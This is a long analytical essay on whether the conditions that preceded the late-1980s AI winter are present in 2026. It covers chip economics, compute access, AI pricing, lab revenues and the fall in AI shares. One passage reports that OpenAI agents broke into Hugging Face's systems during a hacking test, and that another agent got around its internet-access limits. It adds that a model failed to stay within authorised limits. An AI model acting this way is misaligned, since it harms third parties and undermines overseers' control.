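Nvidia is in a very different position from Symbolics, however. Senator points out that manufacturers in the 1980s made AI hardware in small amounts, mainly for research laboratories, whereas it now comes from some of the world's best-capitalised companies, of which Nvidia is the most valuable. Sun could undercut Symbolics because it had many customers outside AI, whose purchases helped pay for better machines. Nvidia itself now has the advantage of scale that Sun had. A rival can't easily build a larger business outside AI and then move into it, because AI data centres are now among the biggest buyers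 of advanced chips.

Nvidia's rivals include AMD, which sells similar processors, and big customers such as Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres. These customers are trying to replace Nvidia's fairly flexible processors with chips that tend to be more specialised, whereas in 1987 general-purpose computers were replacing specialised ones. If they succeed, computing will probably become cheaper for some of the largest AI developers. Nvidia's shareholders would suffer, which could frighten other investors, but AI research might benefit.

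There is little sign of undercutting so far. Nvidia is still the most valuable company in its industry, which would be unlikely if it were losing its market to cheap substitutes. That is only moderately reassuring, since Symbolics had its best year in 1986 and was in crisis by 1987. A more useful indicator is how easily developers can move their programs to other chips. Many have built their work around Nvidia's programming tools, which makes switching expensive. Lucid removed a similar barrier for Lisp programmers, who could then compare machines largely on price.

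### Who can get enough computing power?

In 1988 a researcher could buy a Sun workstation for $14,000 and use it both to write an AI program and to run it. Now, running a model that somebody else has trained can be cheap, but training a leading model takes a cluster of many thousands of processors, which few organisations other than large companies can afford.

Open-weight models have made it possible for many more people to run AI, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can download and use them. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models were about four months behind the best closed ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the lag was one year. If the two estimates are comparable, the gap has narrowed a lot.

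A lag measured in months can make access look better than it is. The largest open-weight models still need several data-centre processors to run, so a student with a laptop has to use a smaller model or rent hardware. Gundlach and colleagues also compared models on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, as of November 2025. They found that open-weight models gave the best results for the money at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly had the top scores.

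Access to training remains concentrated. Senator links the cost of infrastructure to researchers moving from universities to industry, and the president's proposed cuts to NSF's computing budget would have widened the gap between the two. Companies now own the rare machines and, at least in training, still have the standing that those machines give them.

The developers of the most advanced models might lose their advantage later. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* argues that models on a budget of $1,000 a year will begin to improve faster than the most advanced ones within a few years, because extra computing brings quickly diminishing returns. Better chips and more efficient programs help everybody, but a developer who has already used an enormous amount of computing has less left to gain.

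Suppose, as an invented example, that the first tenfold increase in computing adds 16 points to a model's score, the next adds 8, then 4, 2, 1 and so on. A small model that has had two such increases scores 24, and a leading model that has had four scores 30. If chips and programs then improve enough to give both another tenfold increase, the small model rises to 28 and the leader to 31. Even if the leader's developer also spends ten times as much money, its score reaches only 31.5, and the gap still shrinks from 6 points to 3.5.

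This argument is weakest on how much each extra point is worth. The last few points may separate a model that can finish a long job from one that makes a fatal mistake near the end, and customers might pay heavily for them. Thompson also co-wrote *The Price of Progress*, which found that the cost of running the leading models was still rising steeply. The findings are compatible, since developers can keep paying more for smaller gains, but they suggest that some people think the gains are worth buying.

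If Thompson is right, lost standing could do more harm than it seems to have done in the 1980s. A company that spends billions on a model expects to charge for it. If anyone can download something nearly as good four months later, the company has little time to earn the money back, and investors may decide that the next model isn't worth funding. The university laboratories of the 1980s had no such revenue to lose. But researchers outside those companies would get better models than they could ever have trained, so research need not fall as much as investment.

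### Are AI chips getting cheaper?

Computing can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive. If a new processor costs twice as much as the old one but does three times the work, each calculation costs a third less. Thompson shows that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell across generations of Nvidia's data-centre processors. So over the long run, the claim that computing is getting cheaper holds for the hardware itself.

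Rental prices can move differently because they also depend on how scarce the processors are. When supply catches up with demand, the hourly rent of an old processor should fall as better ones arrive. If the rent rises instead, customers are probably short of capacity.

The memory shortage has put upward pressure on the price of computing. AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and the few companies that make it also supply ordinary computers and phones. When these companies switch production to AI, memory can become more expensive for everybody, which can raise the price of an ordinary computer. In the 1980s, by contrast, the mass market made parts cheaper and drew customers away from AI hardware.

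### The price of a fixed level of ability

Most claims that AI has become dramatically cheaper are about using models, not buying hardware. Developers usually charge by the token, a piece of text often a little shorter than a word. In November 2022, processing a million tokens cost about $20 with a model at the level of GPT-3.5, the kind of model behind the first version of ChatGPT. By October 2024, it cost $0.07 with a model of similar ability. The price fell by a factor of about 285 in 23 months, or roughly 19 per year.

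The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, found that prices fell somewhat more slowly. It tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. For the lower of two scores, the price per token fell 1,000-fold in three years, or tenfold a year. For the higher score, it had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. The firm acknowledges that developers can train a model on the test itself, which may make a cheap model look better than it is.

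The price per token is misleading when models use different numbers of tokens. Suppose an old model costs $20 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, so the answer costs $0.01. A new model costs $0.07 per million tokens but reasons step by step and uses 10,000 tokens, so its answer costs $0.0007. The price per token has fallen about 285-fold, but the price per answer has fallen only about 14-fold.

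Gundlach and colleagues tried to correct for this. For each model they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a whole test by the lowest price on offer at the time. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, and their tests cover science questions, competition mathematics and software engineering. They then fitted an equation of this form:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time in years

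The score term accounts for improvement getting harder near the top, so going from 90 to 95 percent counts for about as much as going from 50 to 68 percent. The quantity of interest is c, which measures how price changes over time for models with the same score. If c is −2, for example, the price falls by a factor of e², or about 7.4, every year.

The study found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. This counts only models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. Among all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. The result for software engineering is the least certain because it rests on only 19 models.

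Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with the different results of Cottier and colleagues, who studied prices per token, and Erol and colleagues, who studied the price of a correct answer. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average.

| Estimate | Price of what? | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| The $20 example | A token at GPT-3.5's level | 19-fold |
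| a16z | A token at a fixed MMLU score | About 10-fold |
| Cottier and colleagues | A token at a fixed score on a test | 10-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | A correct answer on two mathematics tests | 3.2-fold and 24.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test at a fixed score | 5-fold to 10-fold |

At the rate that Gundlach and colleagues found, $20 would have fallen to between 24 and 91 cents after 23 months, not 7 cents. The comparison is loose because their data begin later, and prices may have fallen unusually fast when the technology was new. The rate also varied widely with the models' ability. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest.

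Cheaper hardware probably does not account for most of the fall in AI prices. Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of running them because any company can offer them. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they found that the price of AI still fell about threefold a year. They attribute this to better methods, such as models that use only part of their network for each token, and estimate that these methods contributed more than either cheaper hardware or competition between sellers. A fall in the price of AI is therefore poor evidence for Hendler's condition, since the price could keep falling for some time even if chips stopped getting cheaper.

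Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running leading models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and used more tokens. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on an earlier ARC-AGI test. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending.

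This rising cost is also the main difference between AI today and expert-system software when its prices collapsed. Teknowledge's customers could do roughly what they wanted with a $99 program and had little reason to spend the savings on more software. AI users have so far tended to spend much of what they save on larger models and longer answers. As long as they do, sellers can cut the price per token sharply without losing revenue. If customers decided that last year's models were good enough, the same price cuts would start to reduce revenue.

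### Cheap, dear and concentrated on the same day

Whether AI computing seems cheap in late 2026 depends on who is buying it and for what. A shopkeeper who wants to sort customers' emails by subject would call it cheap, because a model at the level of 2022 can do the job and processing a million tokens costs a few cents. A law firm that wants the most reliable model available to check long contracts may well pay more per contract than it did two years ago, and would call AI expensive. A university group that wants to train a rival to the leading models would find computing power concentrated in a few companies, and couldn't get enough processors at any price it could afford.

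All three are right, so a writer could find a true example among them to show either that Hendler's condition was present or that it was absent. The university group comes closest to what he probably meant, because its problem is who owns the machines. Ownership was spreading quickly in the 1980s. Today the use of AI is spreading quickly but the means to build the best systems are not, so on that reading the condition is at most half present.

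## What else preceded the late-1980s winter, and is it present now?

Hendler's three conditions don't directly explain why companies no longer wanted expert systems by the late 1980s. Thomas Haigh and Ted Senator, both looking back during the current boom, put more weight on how AI companies had treated their customers and sponsors. The field had promised too much, its products broke easily and cost a lot to maintain, and private investors lost patience.

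### Promises that outran results

Senator thinks the most obvious lesson of the 1980s is that AI researchers should be careful about what they claim. He thinks excitement about expert systems overrode careful analysis of their limits and led to the winter. Haigh gives some examples in Communications of the ACM. Edward Feigenbaum called for a national programme on expert systems, a kind of space shuttle project, and warned that without massive public investment Japan would overtake the United States in computing. Doug Lenat estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge for his Cyc project would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn everything else by reading. According to Haigh, an industrial consortium gave Lenat 400 researchers and more than $500 million. Cyc still exists, but it never learned to educate itself by reading.

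Overpromising can't explain the timing of the winter, though. Herbert Simon's forecast in 1960 was at least as bold as anything Feigenbaum said, and ARPA increased its support for AI in the years that followed. Overpromising probably does explain how far the damage spread. Sponsors who have heard that expert systems are the future of AI will doubt the rest of the field when expert systems fail. Drew McDermott feared this kind of backlash in 1984.

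### Brittle products and their upkeep

Customers gradually discovered what expert systems could not do. In Senator's account, the programs were brittle, lacked common sense, could not learn and handled incomplete information badly. Even a program that worked might save little. A program that diagnoses diseases, for example, leaves most of a doctor's day unchanged because diagnosis is a small part of the job. An airline reservation may pass through several agents over several days. The database handles most of this process, and an AI program is useful only if it connects closely to the database.

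Another problem was that companies such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp mainly sold "shells", inference engines without any rules. Collecting the rules was the expensive part, so customers wanted products that already contained the knowledge for their business. Those who bought a shell still needed scarce specialists to add the rules.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. University and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and their inventors won Turing Awards. University-linked startups then sold both as software for companies to build on. Relational databases became standard in large companies and made Oracle one of the world's most successful businesses. Expert systems did not become standard, because few customers had the skills to maintain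 them.

### Do these causes explain the winter better than Hendler's?

The brittleness and high upkeep of expert systems explain the start of the winter better than Hendler's conditions do. The documented funding cuts of the 1970s came too early to have started it, and DARPA retreated only after it had begun. Cheap workstations ruined the makers of Lisp machines, but they don't explain why companies that sold AI software for ordinary computers shrank too. A customer who can't keep an expert system working has no use for the software or the hardware, so brittleness and upkeep can account for both declines.

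Database companies sold to many of the same kinds of customer as expert-system companies in the same years, while the same computers were getting cheaper, and they thrived. This suggests that something about expert systems themselves made the difference, but it is only one comparison, and databases also met a need that every large company had.

Upkeep explains much less about why the winter lasted. University groups that had never sold an expert system lost grants because DARPA and other sponsors changed their priorities, not because of other people's maintenance bills. Falling government funding does therefore help explain the winter's length.

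The loss of private investment was part of the winter, so calling it a cause of the winter is partly circular. It can only help explain the later fall in research funding.

### How the two booms differ

The current boom is much bigger than the one in the 1980s. Senator counted 264 papers at the 2025 AAAI conference with LLMs in their titles, up from 72 in 2024 and two in 2023. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title. He also cites a Stanford estimate that companies invested more than $252 billion in AI in 2024. After inflation, that is over eighty times the roughly $1 billion estimated for 1985, although the two estimates probably don't count the same things.

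LLMs also get their knowledge from text on the internet instead of from interviews with specialists. As Senator points out, this knowledge is extensive and easy to get, but nobody has checked it, and it is hard to inspect inside the network. A knowledge engineer could trace a mistake to a single rule, but the developer of an LLM usually can't. Most of the work of collecting knowledge has therefore gone, but checking the answers takes more work than it used to.

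Upkeep is now easier to share. DEC's specialists maintained rules that only DEC could use, while an LLM developer can improve one model for all its customers at once. Customers still have to connect the model to their own data, test it, check its output and repeat some of this when a new version arrives. That labour is the closest modern equivalent of maintaining rules, and few companies publish what it costs them.

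The big recurring cost for developers is computing. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 56 cents for every dollar of revenue. The same calculation for a year earlier gives about $1.70, so revenue has grown faster than these costs.

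### Do companies gain anything from AI?

In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, 37 percent of respondents reported any effect of AI on their company's operating profit. That share had not risen, although companies were using AI more. This is worrying because expert systems also spread through companies before many companies found that the systems didn't pay. But managers may find a small effect on profit hard to detect, and competition can lead companies to pass the benefit on to customers as lower prices.

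Senator repeats a more dramatic claim, from MIT's NANDA project, that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots are failing. The project's 2025 report, *The GenAI Divide*, supports a narrower claim. The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They estimated that 60 percent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a particular task, 20 percent had run a pilot and 5 percent had successfully put such a tool into use.

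The other 95 percent therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Of those that did, about one in four succeeded. General chatbots did much better, and around 40 percent of organisations reported deploying one. Critics also complained that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that a project could count as a failure merely because nobody had measured its effect on profit. The 95 percent figure is poor evidence that AI doesn't work in business, although most organisations that ran a pilot still didn't succeed.

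Buyers say they will keep spending on AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) surveyed 180 senior technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 73 percent expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year and none planned to cut them, even though many expected to wait years for a payoff. The survey ran from May to July, before the autumn fall in share prices. Such plans are also a weak guide to what buyers will do after a disappointment, since big companies were still setting up AI groups in the mid-1980s, before the winter.

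### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except AI, so their revenue is a better measure of demand than most surveys. Some of the figures are much more reliable than others:

| Company and period | Revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Company filing, should be audited |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company filing, probably unaudited |
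| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | Leaked accounts, reportedly audited |
| OpenAI, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion | Press report, unaudited |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion a year | Unnamed sources, unaudited |

Anthropic disclosed its figures in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November before selling shares to the public. American rules require companies to have the full-year accounts in such a filing audited, but generally not the latest quarters. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, takes OpenAI's 2025 figure from a statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's costs that year were $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar it earned.

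Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, to $16.96 billion. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months, compared with about 950 a year earlier. Most of the nine-month net loss of $104 billion came from changes in the value of debts that lenders can convert into shares. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million in the third quarter, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

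OpenAI has done worse since September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), by Wall Street Journal reporters in Hindustan Times, put its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's target. The article attributed much of the shortfall to a weak reception for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding revenue from current subscriptions to a full-year projection of recent usage. For a growing company, this figure will be higher than one based on revenue already earned. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $40 billion.

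Even the starting point is uncertain. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters had put annualised revenue at $50 billion for September, but Axios reported nearly $70 billion at the end of that month. If Axios was right, OpenAI's revenue fell sharply in two months. The two outlets may instead have been reporting different measures.

Customers may have left OpenAI for Anthropic, or they may have stopped increasing their total spending on AI. Only the second would resemble 1987. Anthropic's accounts stop at the end of September, so they don't show which happened. Its results for the last quarter of 2026 will be unusually good evidence, because if customers only switched, OpenAI's missing growth should appear there.

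The most dangerous promises of this boom may concern revenue more than technology. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster in 2026 than most people expected. But OpenAI has committed to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which is fifteen years of revenue at November's rate. Anthropic's commitments come to $895.4 billion, or about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Both companies can meet these commitments only if their revenue keeps growing quickly. A lab can survive a year of slower technical progress than it hoped for, but if its bills are fixed, it may not survive several years of disappointing sales growth.

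### The fall in AI shares

Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia's share price fell 47.5 percent from its record high on 6 October 2026 to 20 November. Over the same period, the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, fell 17.9 percent and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6 percent. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion, but this did not stop the fall.

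Share prices then swung sharply. Nvidia had its best day in 23 years on 23 November and lost much of the gain within two days. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, it closed at $138.81, 43 percent below its peak of $243.37.

James Mackintosh, a Wall Street Journal columnist, compared the fall with the end of the dot-com bubble in an article carried by Mint (2026). He looked at seven technology companies that were already around in 2000, and measured how far each had fallen from its high:

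| Company | 2000 | 2026, to late November |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall was 52 percent in 2000 and 51 percent in 2026. Mackintosh thinks that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has certainly burst, and that nobody can know yet whether a bigger one is bursting too. Some of these shares had risen very quickly. Micron, a memory-chip maker, almost quadrupled in three months before losing more than half its value.

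People have offered at least four explanations for the fall:

- Returns: investors doubt that AI will earn enough to justify the data centres. Kyle Rodda, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*, thought that this fear drove the whole decline.
- Borrowing: companies are building with debt while interest rates are rising. The economist Krishna Guha, quoted in International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, said that the central bank was not the main cause but that the timing was no coincidence.
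- Nvidia: its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November during a scandal and returned eleven days later. Congress is also investigating how some of its best chips reached China.
- Politics: in the November elections, voters backed moratoriums on new data centres. New tariffs and export controls could also reduce sales.

Nvidia's scandal can't explain why Oracle and Seagate fell further than Nvidia. Higher interest rates tend to hurt most shares, yet on 4 December more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks wipe out Wall Street's* (2026). Doubts about the returns from AI fit the pattern best, although the other causes probably made the fall steeper.

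Investors also distinguished between AI companies. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that CoreWeave, which rents computing power to OpenAI, fell 12.2 percent that day and Oracle, another big OpenAI supplier, fell 9.4 percent. Meta, which builds data centres mainly for itself, hardly moved, and Anthropic rose 4.1 percent to a record. Investors who had given up on AI as a whole would have sold Anthropic too.

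### Has spending followed share prices?

The largest companies have hardly cut their plans. International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) gives these forecasts of capital spending, most of it on AI, for 2026:

- Amazon: about $220 billion
- Alphabet, Google's parent: $195 to $205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 to $190 billion
- Meta: $135 to $145 billion

These forecasts add up to at least $720 billion, roughly three times what the four companies spent two years earlier. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion. Microsoft trimmed its forecast in its latest results, while Alphabet expected another significant rise in 2027. Some of the growth reflects only higher component prices, which Meta gave as a reason for raising its forecast earlier in the year. The companies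 made most of these forecasts around the end of October, before the worst of the market fall.

PYMNTS cites a November Bank of America survey in which 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre builders to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 percent wanted companies to spend more.

The cash flows of Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle give a rough idea of how far their spending could fall if lenders cut them off. Together they spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. If they could not borrow and spent only the cash from their operations, the total would fall by 14 percent to $198.6 billion, still nearly twice the $105.8 billion of a year earlier. The real cut would be larger, because this calculation pools the companies' cash, and Microsoft, which covered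 its own spending, would not give its surplus to Oracle. Even so, the five companies could keep building without credit at a rate that seemed enormous in 2025.

Analysts at the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), also expect spending to keep rising. They estimate that these five companies and CoreWeave could together spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, and they don't expect demand for computing to shrink. But they warn that higher borrowing costs could eventually restrain spending, especially at weaker companies. In mid-2026, the five companies had about $2.8 trillion of commitments, most of which don't appear in their adjusted debt. These included about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

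The pressure is easier to see at companies that depend on outside money. OpenAI had wanted to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and is now seeking $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Firmus, an Australian data-centre company, pulled back from selling shares to the public. A cut at one AI company can also hurt others, because they are one another's customers. By some estimates OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's future orders, so OpenAI's disappointing sales threaten Oracle's income and its lenders. A columnist for NDTV Profit (2026) expects such arrangements to unwind in 2027. Symbolics faced a similar risk because many of its customers bought Lisp machines with DARPA grants.

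Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, up about 170 percent in a year. Because that figure covers all staff and predates most of the fall in share prices, it can't show whether AI companies have since hired fewer researchers.

A fall in share prices is therefore not yet an AI winter. When one investor sells Nvidia shares to another at half the old price, Nvidia loses no money and no researcher loses a grant. The harm comes later, if companies can't raise new money or managers become more cautious. A winter also requires funding and interest to stay low for years, and these shares had been falling for only two months. A technology can also spread while share prices stay down. The internet became part of nearly everyone's life after the dot-com crash, although by Mackintosh's account Cisco, which makes internet equipment, took until December 2025 to regain its share price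 of March 2000.

### Disillusionment, realism or explosion

Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, people expected too much, so research funding dries up, companies shut down their pilots and investment stops. Grant applicants avoid the word "AI", and writers explain why the technology failed. In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology does well and make it one component of larger systems. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He classes expert systems as disillusionment and the internet as explosion, and he hopes for and expects realism this time.

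Little of what he lists under disillusionment has happened yet. Companies still want the AI label, the largest ones are still increasing their investment, and articles about a bubble mostly argue that AI is too expensive, not that it doesn't work. Investors who sell Oracle and buy Anthropic on the same day are acting more as people would under realism. David Lebovitz of JPMorgan likewise says, in The Week's October round-up *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026), that markets have begun to distinguish among AI companies and among the ways they finance themselves.

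But realism and disillusionment start in much the same way, with investors asking harder questions. Financial analysts who have followed the whole fall in share prices still disagree about 2027. NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Muted As Nvidia's Huang Triggers Rotation Out Of Tech* reports that strategists at JPMorgan think the fall has made shares more attractive, while those at Kepler expect technology shares to be lower by the end of next year. Even a crash doesn't rule out explosive progress in AI, since the internet transformed the world despite its crash in 2000.

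### Slowing down by choice

AI companies also slowed some of their own work in 2026, for reasons that had little to do with money. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

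In September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models when tools were involved. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

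In a slump, sponsors stop paying because they think the technology can do too little. OpenAI stopped because its agents had done things nobody had authorised, and it kept the money, computers and researchers it needed to start again. It restarted the delayed run within weeks and was selling GPT-6.2 by the end of November.

However, a chosen slowdown and a slump can look alike from outside, because both lead to fewer new models and slower sales. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal blamed GPT-6.2, but shelving Astra may have contributed too. If so, part of what investors took for weak demand resulted from a safety decision. A chosen slowdown could also turn into a slump, because a company with $750 billion of commitments can't go without new products for long.

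Senator worries that accidents could also cause a winter in another way. If companies race to deploy AI without understanding the risks, he thinks, a disaster could bring harsh regulation and end funding for research as well as for products. Nothing on that scale happened in 2026. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and his company repeated its concerns about dangerous AI in its prospectus, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026).

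Voters who back a moratorium on data centres could slow AI even if customers and developers wanted more of it. Investment would fall, as it does in a slump, but computing would become scarcer and probably more expensive. After 1987, machines were available but few people wanted to buy them.

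## Why can people agree on the facts and still disagree on whether the conditions hold?

Two people could agree that NSF's budget fell by less than 1 percent in 2026, that nearly everyone calls GPT-6 Astra "AI", and that training a leading model takes thousands of processors. They could still disagree about whether Hendler's conditions hold. They may define a word differently, measure different things or combine the conditions differently. They may also disagree about what caused the late-1980s winter, or have a stake in the answer.

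Economists have argued in much the same way about recessions, and for far longer, so their experience helps with several of these disagreements.

### Words without a threshold

"Falling", "eroded" and "cheaper" are vague in the way that "heap" is. Taking one grain from a heap of sand still leaves a heap, but if you keep taking grains, eventually there is no heap. Likewise, nobody can name the dollar at which a stable research budget becomes a falling one. Some cases are still clear. If Congress halved funding for AI research, everyone would call that a fall.

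Federal funding for AI research in 2026 was probably a borderline case. If AI kept its share of the research budget, its funding fell 4.5 percent, from $4.19 billion in 2025 to roughly $4.0 billion, or 7.3 percent after adjusting for 3 percent inflation. Someone who counts any fall would say the condition holds, while someone who requires a 10 percent fall would say it doesn't. With a 5 percent threshold, the answer depends on whether they adjust for inflation.

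People can also confuse whether something is rising or falling with how high it is. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates American recessions, does so by whether the economy is growing or shrinking. According to its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure*, the recession that began in December 2007 ended in June 2009, although employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. Somebody looking for work in 2011 might reasonably have thought the recession was still going on.

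"Falling government funding" also describes a direction, but Hendler's explanation depends on funding being low as well, because he thought a shortage of research had left companies without new ideas. Funding can fall from a record high without yet being scarce, and it can stay scarce for years while rising from almost nothing.

Even "AI winter" has several meanings. In a discussion published by AIhub, the roboticist Oskar von Stryk said it could mean that overheated expectations cool down, that funding falls, or that progress stops. Another participant thought people usually mean the loss of funding. In the autumn of 2026, investors' expectations cooled sharply while the biggest companies kept spending and models kept improving, so those months could look like the start of a winter by the first definition but not by the other two.

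### Choosing what to measure

In Treasury & Risk's *How to Know Whether the US Is Approaching a Recession* (April 2025), the columnist John Authers said that surveys suggested a recession had already begun. The confidence of consumers and small businesses had never dropped like that without a recession following. But unemployment was fine and inflation was coming down, so the "hard" data suggested a slowdown at most.

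The NBER had not announced a new recession by October 2025. That doesn't quite settle who was right about April, because its committee has taken as long as a year to announce that a recession had started.

Evidence about AI can also support different conclusions depending on what is counted. AI seems to have slumped in the 1970s if one counts grants to the leading laboratories, but to have grown if one counts members of SIGART. Both measurements are real, but they stand for different things, so a historian has to argue for one or explain how they fit together.

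Even good indicators can conflict for a long time when one lags behind another. After the American recession of 1990–91 ended, unemployment kept rising for 15 months. In AI, the number of new doctorates would lag several years behind a cut in grants, so it could still be rising while the condition was clearly present.

The best indicator can also change. NBER's committee normally pays little attention to new claims for unemployment benefits because monthly employment figures are more reliable. But in March 2020 the employment survey covered the middle of the month and missed the collapse at the end, so the committee relied on the claims. Similarly, the price of a workstation is no longer a good guide to who can do AI research, as it was in 1988.

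This flexibility is sensible, but it makes it easy for people to find whatever they are looking for. Suppose a condition has four plausible indicators, and each has a 30 percent chance of falling in a given year even when nothing is wrong. If they vary independently, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent. A writer who chooses the indicator after seeing the figures can therefore report a decline in most years. Naming the indicator in advance would prevent this, but it would also have prevented the committee from using the claims in 2020.

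### Two assessors and one word

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn argued in the 1970s that scientists can agree on what makes a theory good and still choose different theories. They may all want a theory to be accurate, simple and fruitful, yet weigh these virtues differently. People who accept Hendler's list can likewise disagree because they weigh its conditions differently, and Wilson's word "confluence" doesn't specify how much weight each condition should get.

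Suppose Ana and Ben both give each of the three conditions a 50 percent chance of holding and treat them as independent. Ana takes "confluence" to mean that a winter needs all three, so she puts the chance that this requirement is met at ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5 percent. Ben thinks any one is enough. His requirement fails only if all three are absent, which also has a 12.5 percent chance, so he puts the chance that it is met at 87.5 percent.

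Ana and Ben agree about every condition, but their answers are 75 points apart. That gap equals the chance that only one or two of the three conditions hold, because those are the only cases in which they disagree. Better evidence could therefore widen the gap. If both learned for certain that government funding was falling and that the other two conditions were absent, Ana's answer would fall to 0 percent and Ben's would rise to 100.

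The conditions are unlikely to be independent, though. A general loss of confidence in AI could lead governments to cut grants and researchers to distance themselves from the field's products. Suppose there is an even chance of this happening. If it happens, each condition has an 80 percent chance of holding, and if it doesn't, each has a 20 percent chance. Each condition still has an even chance overall, but the chance that all three hold is ½ × 0.8³ + ½ × 0.2³, or 26 percent.

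One condition could also make another less likely. A government might cut AI grants because the industry is doing so well without them, so funding would be most likely to fall when AI's successes are well recognised. In the extreme case, exactly one or two of the three conditions would hold at any given time.

| How the conditions are linked | Ana: all three needed | Any two needed | Ben: any one enough |
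|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| Partly driven by a loss of confidence | 26% | 50% | 74% |
| All hold or none do | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One or two always hold | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Ana and Ben agree only if the conditions are always all present or all absent. In that case, checking one condition would be as good as checking all three.

These percentages are the chance that each person's requirement for a winter is met, not the chance of a winter. Someone who thinks each condition only adds to the risk would calculate differently. Suppose Carla puts the chance of a winter in the next ten years at 5 percent if no condition holds, and adds 10 percentage points for each one that does. She expects one and a half conditions to hold on average, so her forecast is 20 percent in every row of the table. She can calculate this without knowing how the conditions are linked, but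 she needs estimates of how much risk each one adds, and no one has reliable ones.

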